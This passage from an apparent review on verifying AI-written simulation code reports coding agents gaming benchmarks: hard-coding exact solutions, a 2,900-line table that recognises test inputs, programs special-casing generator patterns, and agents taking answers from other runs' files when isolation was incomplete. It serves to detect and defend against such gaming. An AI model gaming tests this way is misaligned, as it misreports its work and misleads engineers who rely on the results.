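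Longer programs offer more room for special cases. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) showed agents tests of individual features but withheld tests that combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. For runs near the worst tenth, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming, although honest mistakes in how features interact would also contribute to it.

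### Do people tune to benchmarks too?

Human developers also exploit known answers, though usually in subtle ways. One sign of this is MacNeal and Harder's complaint that developers rarely published bad results. Fixing a bug that a benchmark reveals is a good use of it, but the result becomes misleading if the developer changes only what the benchmark measures or reports only the problems that went well.

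An analyst can also tune the result without changing the code. On LE10, Seamplex's coarsest mesh came closer to the target stress than a much finer one. Someone who knew the target could stop at the coarser mesh and report the smaller error. A coding agent that can see the target and choose its mesh could do the same without writing any deceptive code.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* mentions AI practitioners who deliberately put benchmark questions into training data to raise their models' scores. No comparable figure exists for how often developers of simulation codes hard-code a target, so nobody can say whether the 11% in Linghu and Wang's experiment is high by human standards. Roache assumed that such coding would be strange based on experience with human developers, who would normally know they had written it and might have to explain it to a colleague. An engineer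 who asks an agent for a program may get no such explanation.

### Keeping the answer from the program

The most direct remedy is to choose the test after the program is finished, so that the program cannot already contain the answer. The tester saves the code, randomly generates a new manufactured solution, such as a sum of sines and exponentials with random coefficients, and runs the order-of-accuracy test without letting the model change the code.

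This requires little more than computing time if the program already accepts an arbitrary source term and boundary data. The tester still has to discard solutions that leave terms of the equation untested or vary too sharply for the mesh. If the program fails and the model revises it using the results, the next test needs a new solution. The tests would still not detect mistakes in the engineer's own loads and boundary conditions.

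*Multi-step SWE* (2026) does something similar with public software tests, changing their inputs so that stored outputs no longer match. In mechanics, this would mean running LE1 with a different hole as well as the published one.

Choosing the manufactured solution after the model has written the code does not help if the tester then gives that solution to the program. The boundary values come from the chosen solution, and the convenient way to supply them is to pass the function itself. In two dimensions, the program could evaluate that function at interior points too and return the exact answer without solving the problem.

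Giving the program only numerical boundary and source values at individual points, with no formula for either, prevents this. If the agent can see these numbers while it writes the code, the exact solution should combine several functions, because a single sine is easy to recognise and dividing $f$ by $\pi^2$ works as well on numbers as on a formula.

The drawback is that each mesh needs its own set of values at the points where the program uses them, and *PDEAgent-Bench* lets each program use its own mesh. Poor sampling can also make a correct program fail, as Pautz found with Attila.

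Testers can also withhold the shape of the region or the material data. Experts working with Somasekharan and colleagues designed new geometries for the harder OpenFOAM cases instead of reusing tutorials. Linghu and Wang wrote 32 problems with no closed-form solution, some with L-shaped regions or varying material properties, and withheld the reference results. Two agents wrote 128 programs for these problems, all of which passed and solved the equations numerically.

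In a separate experiment, agents wrote 64 programs for the same problems, and Linghu and Wang ran the programs unchanged on altered versions of those problems. All 34 programs that passed the original problem also passed every altered version. For comparison, Linghu and Wang built programs that only combined stored solutions. These passed when the load or the boundary value changed, as the scaled LE1 answer would, but failed whenever the material data or the position of a corner changed.

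The test is less precise when a problem has no exact solution. Linghu and Wang allowed errors of 3% to 10% on such problems, so a program with a load 1% too large could pass. Hidden references can also be wrong, and outsiders cannot check them. In 20 tasks of the main benchmark, the reference used a slightly different region from the one in the task (one corner was at 8/15 instead of 1/2, for example), and all 100 runs on those tasks failed.

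Isolation deals with answers that the agent might find while working. The tester can disconnect the network, keep reference files on another machine and run the final program under an account that cannot read the expected output. This is standard practice in several software benchmarks, but it is easy to miss a way to reach the answers. Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used sometimes left the same information available by another route. In Linghu and Wang's experiment, the formula for the load was accidentally missing from one group of tasks. Four of the 11 submitted programs passed, and those four had taken the formula from programs written in other runs.

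*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that preparing the environment cannot fully solve this, because much depends on how an agent chooses to gather information. Isolation cannot remove what a model learned in training, and it can block legitimate help, such as the documentation search in *MOOSEnger*'s framework. A tester can supply an offline copy of the documentation but must make sure it does not include the benchmark.

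### Reading the code

Although Roache considered reading the source code unnecessary for verification, generated code needs to be read, because even a new problem tests only the parts of the program that it runs. A program could solve new problems correctly but return 92.7 whenever the input matched the dimensions of LE1, which would make its LE1 result worthless as evidence.

The reader follows the calculation backwards from the returned result to check whether that result comes from solving the equations, which is a narrower job than finding every mistake. In a short program, the formula $f/\pi^2$, a table of stored outputs, or a branch that applies only to one benchmark is obvious at once. Two experts classified 250 of Linghu and Wang's passing programs in this way and agreed on 96% of them.

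A reader can start by checking the programs with very small errors. All 125 programs that returned the exact solution had relative errors below $10^{-14}$, and no genuine solver in that experiment had an error nearly that small. Very small errors can also be legitimate, because a correct element should pass a patch test to within rounding error, and a genuine solver can match a numerical reference almost exactly if both use equivalent equations on the same mesh.

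Reading was much less reliable for complicated programs. Linghu and Wang had two experts examine 90 programs whose calculations were hard to trace. The experts agreed that 42 of them did not really solve the problem, and disagreed about 47 others. Linghu and Wang then added a second pattern to each exact solution, derived the new source term and boundary data, edited only the lines that defined the data, and ran all 90 programs. None of the programs returned a stored or recovered answer.

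The experts had often noticed a real limitation, though. Of the 42 programs they had rejected, 27 worked only for problems that shared a special feature of the original. Some calculated one component of the solution and set the other to half of it, which was correct for the original data but would be wrong for most others. An engineer would want to know about this limit, and neither the original test nor the experts' verdict had described it correctly.

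Language models can do some of the code reading. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 caught every known case of special-casing on clear problems and wrongly flagged one legitimate program. There were only 12 known cases of all kinds, so its true error rate could be considerably higher. Reading also caught three of Claude Code's programs that passed every visible and hidden test with a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem.

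Reading a program mainly takes expert time, and longer programs take more of it. An engineer can reduce the work by asking for a short program built on an established solver, with the data in one place and a single path from the solver to the output. That also makes it easier to change the data and rerun the program.

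## What can be certified: the model, the program or the result

An engineer who has tested a generated program, and perhaps read it, still has to decide whether the evidence supports trust in the model that wrote the program, the program itself, or one computed result. Roache thought of certification as applying to a code used for a stated purpose. When a language model writes the code, engineers may be tempted to certify the model instead, because it will also write the next program.

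### What a run of successes shows about a model

Suppose a model has solved all $n$ of its test tasks, and let $p$ be the unknown probability that it fails on a task. If the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

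Any higher failure rate would make the run even less likely.

| Successes, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large $n$ the limit is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The first row applies to each of the 13 FEM-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved in all five trials with SimpleAgent. Their estimated Pass^3 is 100%. But a model that fails a task 45% of the time has a 5% chance of solving it in all five trials, and its true Pass^3, the chance of three successes in a row, is only 17%. Opus 5 is very unlikely to have been that lucky on all 13 tasks, but five trials are too few to rule it out for any one of them.

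Reaching 1% would cost little in computing. Opus 5 with SimpleAgent cost Hamdi and colleagues about $0.45 per trial, so 300 trials would cost about $136. Finding 300 tasks that satisfy the conditions behind the formula is much harder.

The tasks have to be a random sample of those the model will be given in use. Benchmark tasks are not, because researchers choose them to be hard or easy to score. Their prompts may also specify the method in far more detail than an engineer would. A company could sample its own past jobs if it has reliable answers for them, but the resulting limit would not apply to a new kind of job.

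The trials also have to be independent, and repeating tasks undermines this. Sixty tasks with five attempts each make 300 trials, but a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In the extreme case, all five attempts at a task give the same result, so the repeats add no information. The effective $n$ is then 60, and the limit is 4.9% instead of 1.0%. Trials are also not independent if agents can read files left by earlier runs, as some of Linghu and Wang's agents did.

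The count is valid only while the model, the prompt and the tools stay the same, so it restarts from zero when the provider replaces the model. Moving Kimi K3 to OpenHands made it fail a task that it had solved every time in a single pass, and a new version of Claude Fable took far fewer shortcuts than the old one.

Finally, the tester has to recognise a failure. If the check detects only a fraction $d$ of the wrong programs, the probability of seeing no failure is $(1-dp)^n$, and the upper limit on $p$ becomes $(1-0.05^{1/n})/d$. A check that misses half of the wrong programs doubles the limit, to 2% after 300 apparent successes.

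The evidence still has some value after a single failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%, provided the tester fixed the number of trials in advance and did not continue until the figures looked good.

Even when every condition holds, the limit describes an average over many programs. At a failure rate of 1%, an engineer who requests 100 programs has a 63% chance of receiving at least one that is wrong. Finding it requires evidence about the individual program, which the calculation does not provide.

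### A saved program and its evidence

The sampling that makes a language model unpredictable ends once the model has written the program. The order-of-accuracy test then applies to the saved file just as it would to code written by a person, and the result is equally strong for the options tested.

This evidence applies only to that file. If the engineer repeats the request and gets a new program, the old test results show only that the model succeeded once, which adds one to $n$ in the formula above. The old results don't cover an edited version of the file either, since a small edit can turn a factor of $h/2$ into $h$.

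Roy recommends regression tests, which compare a program's output with that of its earlier versions to detect unintended changes. When generated code replaces a verified program, an engineer can test it the same way, using the old program's output as the reference. The comparison covers only the inputs the engineer runs, and it is of little use if nobody verified the old program.

*MOOSEnger* describes a system that ties each test result to the version of the files that was tested. The language model writes a draft, revision $r$. Before any check counts, the software around the model freezes the draft and its supporting files, and it attaches every later test result to that frozen version. If a check fails, the last accepted input stays in place and the model receives the error messages. Its correction becomes revision $r+1$, which has to pass all the checks from the beginning because no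 result from revision $r$ carries over.

Only the surrounding software can accept the model's work, and only after that work passes the required checks, however confident the model is. Under this rule, the agents on FEM-Bench could not have submitted untested late edits.

The developers also limit what each check can be used to claim. For example, a finished run shows only that the file completed the requested operation, and passing a manufactured-solution test shows only that the code met the tester's criterion. Recording these limits stops an engineer from relying on the wrong evidence, but it doesn't make a weak test any stronger.

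An audit of programs for QR factorisation shows how weak a fixed set of tests can be. QR factorisation, a standard step in numerical linear algebra, writes a matrix as the product of two simpler ones. In the summer of 2026, the programming community GPU MODE held a competition for the fastest QR program for graphics processors, open to people and their AI agents. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the five highest-ranked entries, at least one of which was built with coding agents.

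All five programs had passed the competition's 34 test cases. If those cases had been a random sample, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 8.4% on each program's failure rate. Fountoulakis and colleagues then tested the programs on 1,050 cases from the competition's generator, with the same accuracy check. The five programs failed 155, 46, 327, 3 and 357 of them. Three of the failure rates, 15%, 31% and 34%, are well above the limit. The competition's baseline, which calls a standard routine from the chip maker NVIDIA, passed every case.

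The formula failed because its conditions did not hold. Participants could submit repeatedly, and one who did not reach the top five reported making more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. Selecting a program because it passes certain tests makes those tests a biased sample of its behaviour. Four of the five programs also detected patterns that the generator produces and ran special code for them. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a certain pattern, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

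Fountoulakis and colleagues also spread the audit cases evenly over ten families of matrices, some of them deliberately difficult, so the cases are not a random sample of practical use. A user with only well-behaved matrices might see far fewer failures. But the audit shows that these programs were less accurate than their test results suggested.

### Many users or one job

According to Fountoulakis and colleagues, people have trusted numerical software for over five decades mainly because experts wrote and reviewed it. Coding agents now produce programs faster than experts can review them. A new program also lacks the protection that a widely used code gets from users who keep finding its faults.

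Suppose a fault affects one problem in 1,000. Users who run a popular code on 100,000 problems a year will encounter the fault about 100 times. Even if they notice it only one time in 20, the developers will get about five reports, and one correction will help everyone. A program written for one job has a 0.1% chance of encountering the same fault, but if it does, there are no other users who might notice it.

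A 0.1% risk may be acceptable to the engineer with that one job. But a new program can also contain common faults of the kind that users of an old code found long ago. Users' complaints led to corrections in MSC/NASTRAN's elements, but a newly generated element has no such history. The model that wrote it may have learned from public code that includes such corrections, but an engineer cannot tell which ones it has reproduced.

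A program written for one job needs only one type of element, one material model and one kind of load, so its tests can concentrate on those. A user of a large commercial code may be the first to try a particular combination of options. The age of such a code is also less reassuring than it seems, because each release contains new lines that few people have used.

An organisation can get some of the benefit of many users by saving and reusing generated programs that have worked. It can also collect the mistakes it finds, as MacNeal and Harder did with NASTRAN's. Models repeat some mistakes, so a test that exposes a mistake in one program may expose it in the next.

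### Proofs that a computer checks

A test covers only the inputs it runs, while a mathematical proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions, and software called a proof assistant can check each step of the proof. *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) gives such a proof for a complete but very simple simulation program, written in C, that solves the one-dimensional wave equation using central differences in space and time.

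They first added comments to the program that state mathematically what each part should compute, which made the source about four times as long. A tool then converted the program and its comments into 150 statements. If all 150 are true, the program does what its comments claim. Some statements concern safety, such as that the program never reads outside an array and that no number becomes too large to store. Automatic provers proved about 90% of these safety statements, but only half of the statements about the computed values. People proved the rest with the proof assistant Coq.

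The proof covers both sources of numerical error. For a smooth enough solution and a small enough time step, the total error at any time in the simulation is at most

$$C_1(\Delta x^2+\Delta t^2)+\frac{C_2}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $\Delta x$ is the mesh spacing, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and the constants come from the proof. The first part is the discretisation error, which shrinks at second order. The second part is the rounding error, which grows as the time steps get shorter because there are more of them.

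The rounding error was harder to bound. A simple estimate of it doubles at every step and would exceed the solution itself within about fifty steps. But many of the rounding errors cancel, and by tracking this cancellation, Boldo and colleagues showed that the error after $k$ steps is at most $78\times2^{-53}(k+1)(k+2)$ for a solution no larger than 1. After 1,000 steps, the bound is less than $10^{-8}$.

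The Coq files came to more than 16,000 lines, including statements the tools generated. One lemma, that certain coefficients are never negative, was proved only on paper because formalising it would have taken too much work. Boldo and colleagues said that, because of the work involved, they did not plan to repeat the exercise on other equations chosen at random. They also warned that any later change to the program, however small, produces different statements to prove. A proof therefore applies to only one revision of the program, as test results do.

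Language models may reduce the work of proving programs correct. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the language of the Lean proof assistant and proved the converted code correct for every possible input. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe AI provers that complete proofs about production cryptographic code. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step workflow in which models help to write the program, the intermediate claims and the proofs. In each case ordinary software checks the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

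None of these examples is a simulation program, and numerical analysis has been neglected in this field. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, Lean's main library, and found that only 13 of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas concern rounding, stability or convergence in numerical methods. They are building a library called VSCL to fill the gap. AI agents write the statements and proofs, other agents compare the statements with the textbooks they come from, and Lean checks the proofs. By November 2026, VSCL had about 1.7 million lines, covering subjects such as rounding errors, matrix algorithms and the convergence of methods for wave propagation.

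VSCL's theorems assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to represent. They are about algorithms, and connecting them to compiled programs remains future work. An engineer cannot yet get a proof for a generated finite element program. If that becomes routine, regenerating a program will be much less of a concern, since each new version could come with its own proof.

The engineer would still have to read the specification. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random number generator specified only as a function returning a value between 0 and 1. A program that always returns the same number in that range meets this specification, and a computer can prove that it does. Similarly, a proof could confirm a program that solves the bar problem with the wrong load.

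A proof also does not cover whatever surrounds the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes an account of 105 million test runs of a program with Lean proofs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the application code, and the two bugs that turned up were both outside what the proofs covered.

### Checking one answer

An engineer who needs a single stress value may need only a way to check that value, not a correct program. Fountoulakis and colleagues point out that Alan Turing made this distinction in a 1948 paper on rounding errors, where he separated estimating how accurate a method will be from assessing an answer it has already produced.

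Turing's example was the inverse of a matrix, but a single number illustrates the idea. Suppose a program returns 0.33 for the inverse of 3. Multiplying gives $3\times0.33=0.99$, which is 0.01 short of 1. The answer is therefore too low by $0.33\times0.01/0.99$, or about 0.0033. The check does not depend on how the program found 0.33.

A similar check on the loaded bar would substitute the four computed displacements into the four equations that the program solved. If both sides agree, the program has solved those equations. But a program that doubles the load also puts the doubled load into the equations, so its wrong displacements satisfy them. A useful check has to involve the original differential equation, or at least estimate how far the computed answer is from the exact one.

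### Richardson extrapolation

The most common estimate compares the answers from two meshes. It is how an engineer could extrapolate the bar's stresses of 0.115 and 0.060 to about 0.005. Let $f_1$ be a computed quantity on a mesh of size $h$, $f_2$ the same quantity on a mesh of size $2h$, and $f$ the unknown exact value. If the method has order $p$ and the mesh is fine enough for the leading error term to dominate, then

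$$f_1=f+Ch^p,\qquad f_2=f+C(2h)^p.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $Ch^p=(f_2-f_1)/(2^p-1)$, and therefore

$$f=f_1+\frac{f_1-f_2}{2^p-1}.$$

Richardson extrapolation estimates the remaining error as about a third of the difference between the two answers for a second-order method, and as the whole difference for a first-order method. An engineer who asks for a second-order program and unknowingly receives a first-order one will therefore estimate only about a third of the actual error.

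A third mesh guards against that mistake. If $f_3$ is the answer on a mesh of size $4h$, the exact value cancels from the differences, and the observed order is

$$p=\frac{\ln\left[(f_3-f_2)/(f_2-f_1)\right]}{\ln 2}.$$

The example of $-u''=\pi^2\sin(\pi x)$, where the exact displacement at the midpoint is 1, shows what this procedure cannot detect. The table compares the correct program with the one that makes the load 1% too large.

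| | Correct program | Load × 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, $h=1/4$ | 1.0530 | 1.0636 |
| Displacement, $h=1/8$ | 1.0130 | 1.0231 |
| Displacement, $h=1/16$ | 1.0032 | 1.0133 |
| Observed order from the three meshes | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Extrapolated displacement | 1.0000 | 1.0100 |
| Estimated error on the finest mesh | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| True error on the finest mesh | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The faulty program's observed order looks perfect without the exact solution, but it falls to 0.80 on the same meshes when a tester compares the program with that solution. Although both programs converge smoothly, the faulty one converges to the wrong value, 1.01, and extrapolation only finds that value more quickly. Roy therefore insists on verifying the code first, because it makes no sense to estimate a program's discretisation error when coding mistakes affect that error.

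Roy also distinguishes an estimate of the error from a band, which should contain the error with a stated confidence, and a bound, which is guaranteed to contain it. Richardson extrapolation gives an estimate, and the true error is as likely to be larger as smaller. Roache's grid convergence index turns the estimate into a band by multiplying it by a safety factor. Roache recommends a factor of 3 with two meshes, or 1.25 when three meshes confirm the expected order. For the faulty program, these factors give bands of about 1.0% and 0.4%. The true error of 1.3% is outside both because the safety factor allows for uncertainty in the discretisation error, not for a wrong load.

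The theory also assumes a smooth solution. The downward movement of the thick plate LE10 kept growing with every refinement, so extrapolating it would give a precise figure with little meaning.

### A bound that does not depend on the solver

William Prager and John Synge published a stronger kind of check in 1947. It gives a guaranteed bound on the error using the differential equation but no information about the program. In one dimension, the proof takes only a few lines.

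Take a bar of length 1 with $EA=1$, held at both ends, under a load $f$. The exact displacement $u$ satisfies $-u''=f$ and is zero at both ends. Because $EA=1$, its slope $u'$ is also the internal force. Now take two other functions:

- $v$ is the computed displacement. It must be continuous and zero at both ends, but it can otherwise be wrong.
- $s$ is any internal force that balances the load exactly, so that $s'=-f$. It need not be the force in the real bar.

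Both $u'$ and $s$ have the derivative $-f$, so $u'-s$ is a constant. Call it $k$. Then split the difference between the computed slope and $s$ into two parts, $v'-s=(v'-u')+k$, square both sides, and integrate along the bar. The cross term is

$$2k\int_0^1(v'-u')\,dx=2k\,[v-u]_0^1=0,$$

because $v$ and $u$ agree at both ends. Writing $\|g\|$ for the square root of the integral of $g^2$, this leaves

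$$\|v'-s\|^2=\|v'-u'\|^2+k^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\|u'-v'\|\le\|v'-s\|.$$

The left side of the inequality is the unknown error in the internal force. The right side contains only functions that the engineer has.

For a uniform load, $f=1$, a suitable force is $s=1/2-x$. A correct program with two elements gives slopes of 0.25 in the left half and −0.25 in the right half, and the bound is

$$\|v'-s\|=\sqrt{2\int_0^{1/2}(x-0.25)^2\,dx}=0.144.$$

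If a faulty program returns slopes of 0.35 and −0.35, the same calculation gives 0.176. Both figures are valid bounds, whoever wrote the solver.

With two elements, the bounds of 0.144 for the correct program and 0.176 for the faulty one are too close to raise suspicion, because the discretisation error dominates both. With 100 elements, the bound for the correct program falls to 0.003. The bound for the faulty program never falls below about 0.12 on any mesh, because its displacements remain 40% too large. Richardson extrapolation would miss this fault, because the faulty displacement at the middle is 0.175 on every mesh and the estimated error is therefore zero.

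A poor choice of $s$ makes the bound larger but never false. With $s=0.7-x$, which also balances the load, the correct two-element solution gets a bound of 0.247. In this example, $s=1/2-x$ is the exact force, so the bound equals the true error.

With the bound, it also doesn't matter whether a program recalled or guessed the answer. If a program returns an exact formula without solving anything, the bound is zero, which is correct because the formula is right for this problem. If the formula is for another problem, the bound will be large.

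The check is harder for real structures. In two or three dimensions, the engineer cannot find a balanced stress field by simple integration, so a program has to compute one, and the bound must account for any imbalance. Nonlinear materials may need a different argument. The bound also limits an error averaged over the whole body, but an engineer often wants the stress at one point, such as the edge of a hole.

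Even for the simple bar, we still have to assume that the load $f$ and the conditions at the ends are the ones the engineer intended. If the checker reads $f$ from the generated input file, and the file contains an evenly spread load by mistake, the bound will be small even though the answer is wrong.

The checker also has to be correct. Boldo and colleagues argue that error estimators deserve the same care as the programs they check, including proofs of their own code. Fountoulakis and colleagues add that a certificate has to account for rounding errors in the check itself. But a checker can be much shorter than a solver, and it can stay the same while the solvers change. An engineer could verify one checker thoroughly and use it on results from any number of generated programs. Asking the same model to write a new checker each time would lose this advantage, because the new checker could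 share the solver's mistakes.

### Can an agent issue the certificate?

Yang (2026) claims in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* that software can automate this whole process. In Yang's system, one agent turns a request into a structured specification that lists the region, equations, boundary and initial conditions, required outputs and tolerance. A "Judge Agent" then checks, among other things, whether the units agree, whether the problem has a unique and stable solution, and whether the numerical method converges. If the specification passes, a third agent writes and runs the solver, and the Judge examines the result.

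Without the Judge, 56 of 134 test cases (42%) ended in a silent failure. The checks before the run reduced this to 8, and the checks on the result reduced it to 2 (1.5%). The most convincing evidence comes from 72 problems from 12 outside scientists, which an independent coordinator collected before the system ran any of them. The system solved 64 of these (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. It correctly refused three other problems that had no well-defined answer.

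Yang, the paper's only author, works for the company developing the system, which the paper calls a significant conflict of interest. The outside scientists and coordinator reduce this concern, as do three independent researchers who reproduced the results on 12 problems. But Yang had used those 12 problems, which are among the 134 cases, to design the Judge's checks. Another 50 of the 134 were deliberately difficult inputs. Even if all 134 were a random sample of practical use, two failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4.6%.

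The claim that the system certifies errors is less well supported than the claim that it catches them. The paper defines certification as producing a verified upper bound on the error, but the check on the finished result calculates residuals and tests conservation laws and physical limits. These checks are useful but can miss errors. For example, the carbon dioxide simulations that injected too much gas still conserved mass. For three of ten difficult inputs, the solution met the system's error bound and still had unphysical features, such as oscillations or a wrong shock wave. A Prager–Synge bound follows from a short proof with stated assumptions, but Yang's paper does not give an equally clear argument for most of its 12 scientific fields.

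The bound also depends on the specification, which a language model writes, as Yang acknowledges. In 20 requests designed to cause trouble, the model wrote the wrong equations four times. The paper reports in one place that the Judge caught all four, and in another that it catches 75%. These mistakes involved inconsistent units or impossible parameters. The evenly spread load on the bar has the right units and a plausible size, so the Judge would probably not reject it. An engineer can catch that mistake by reading the specification, which is fairly easy in Yang's format.

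The two remaining silent failures point to a limit that better software may not remove. One was a buckling problem, in which a straight column under a large enough load can bend left or right, and both shapes satisfy the equations. An accurate solution for one direction passes every check even if the real column bends the other way. The other was a fluid flow near the speed at which its pattern changes. Yang proposes three ways to recognise such cases, such as changing the load slightly and seeing whether the solution jumps, but has not yet implemented any of them.
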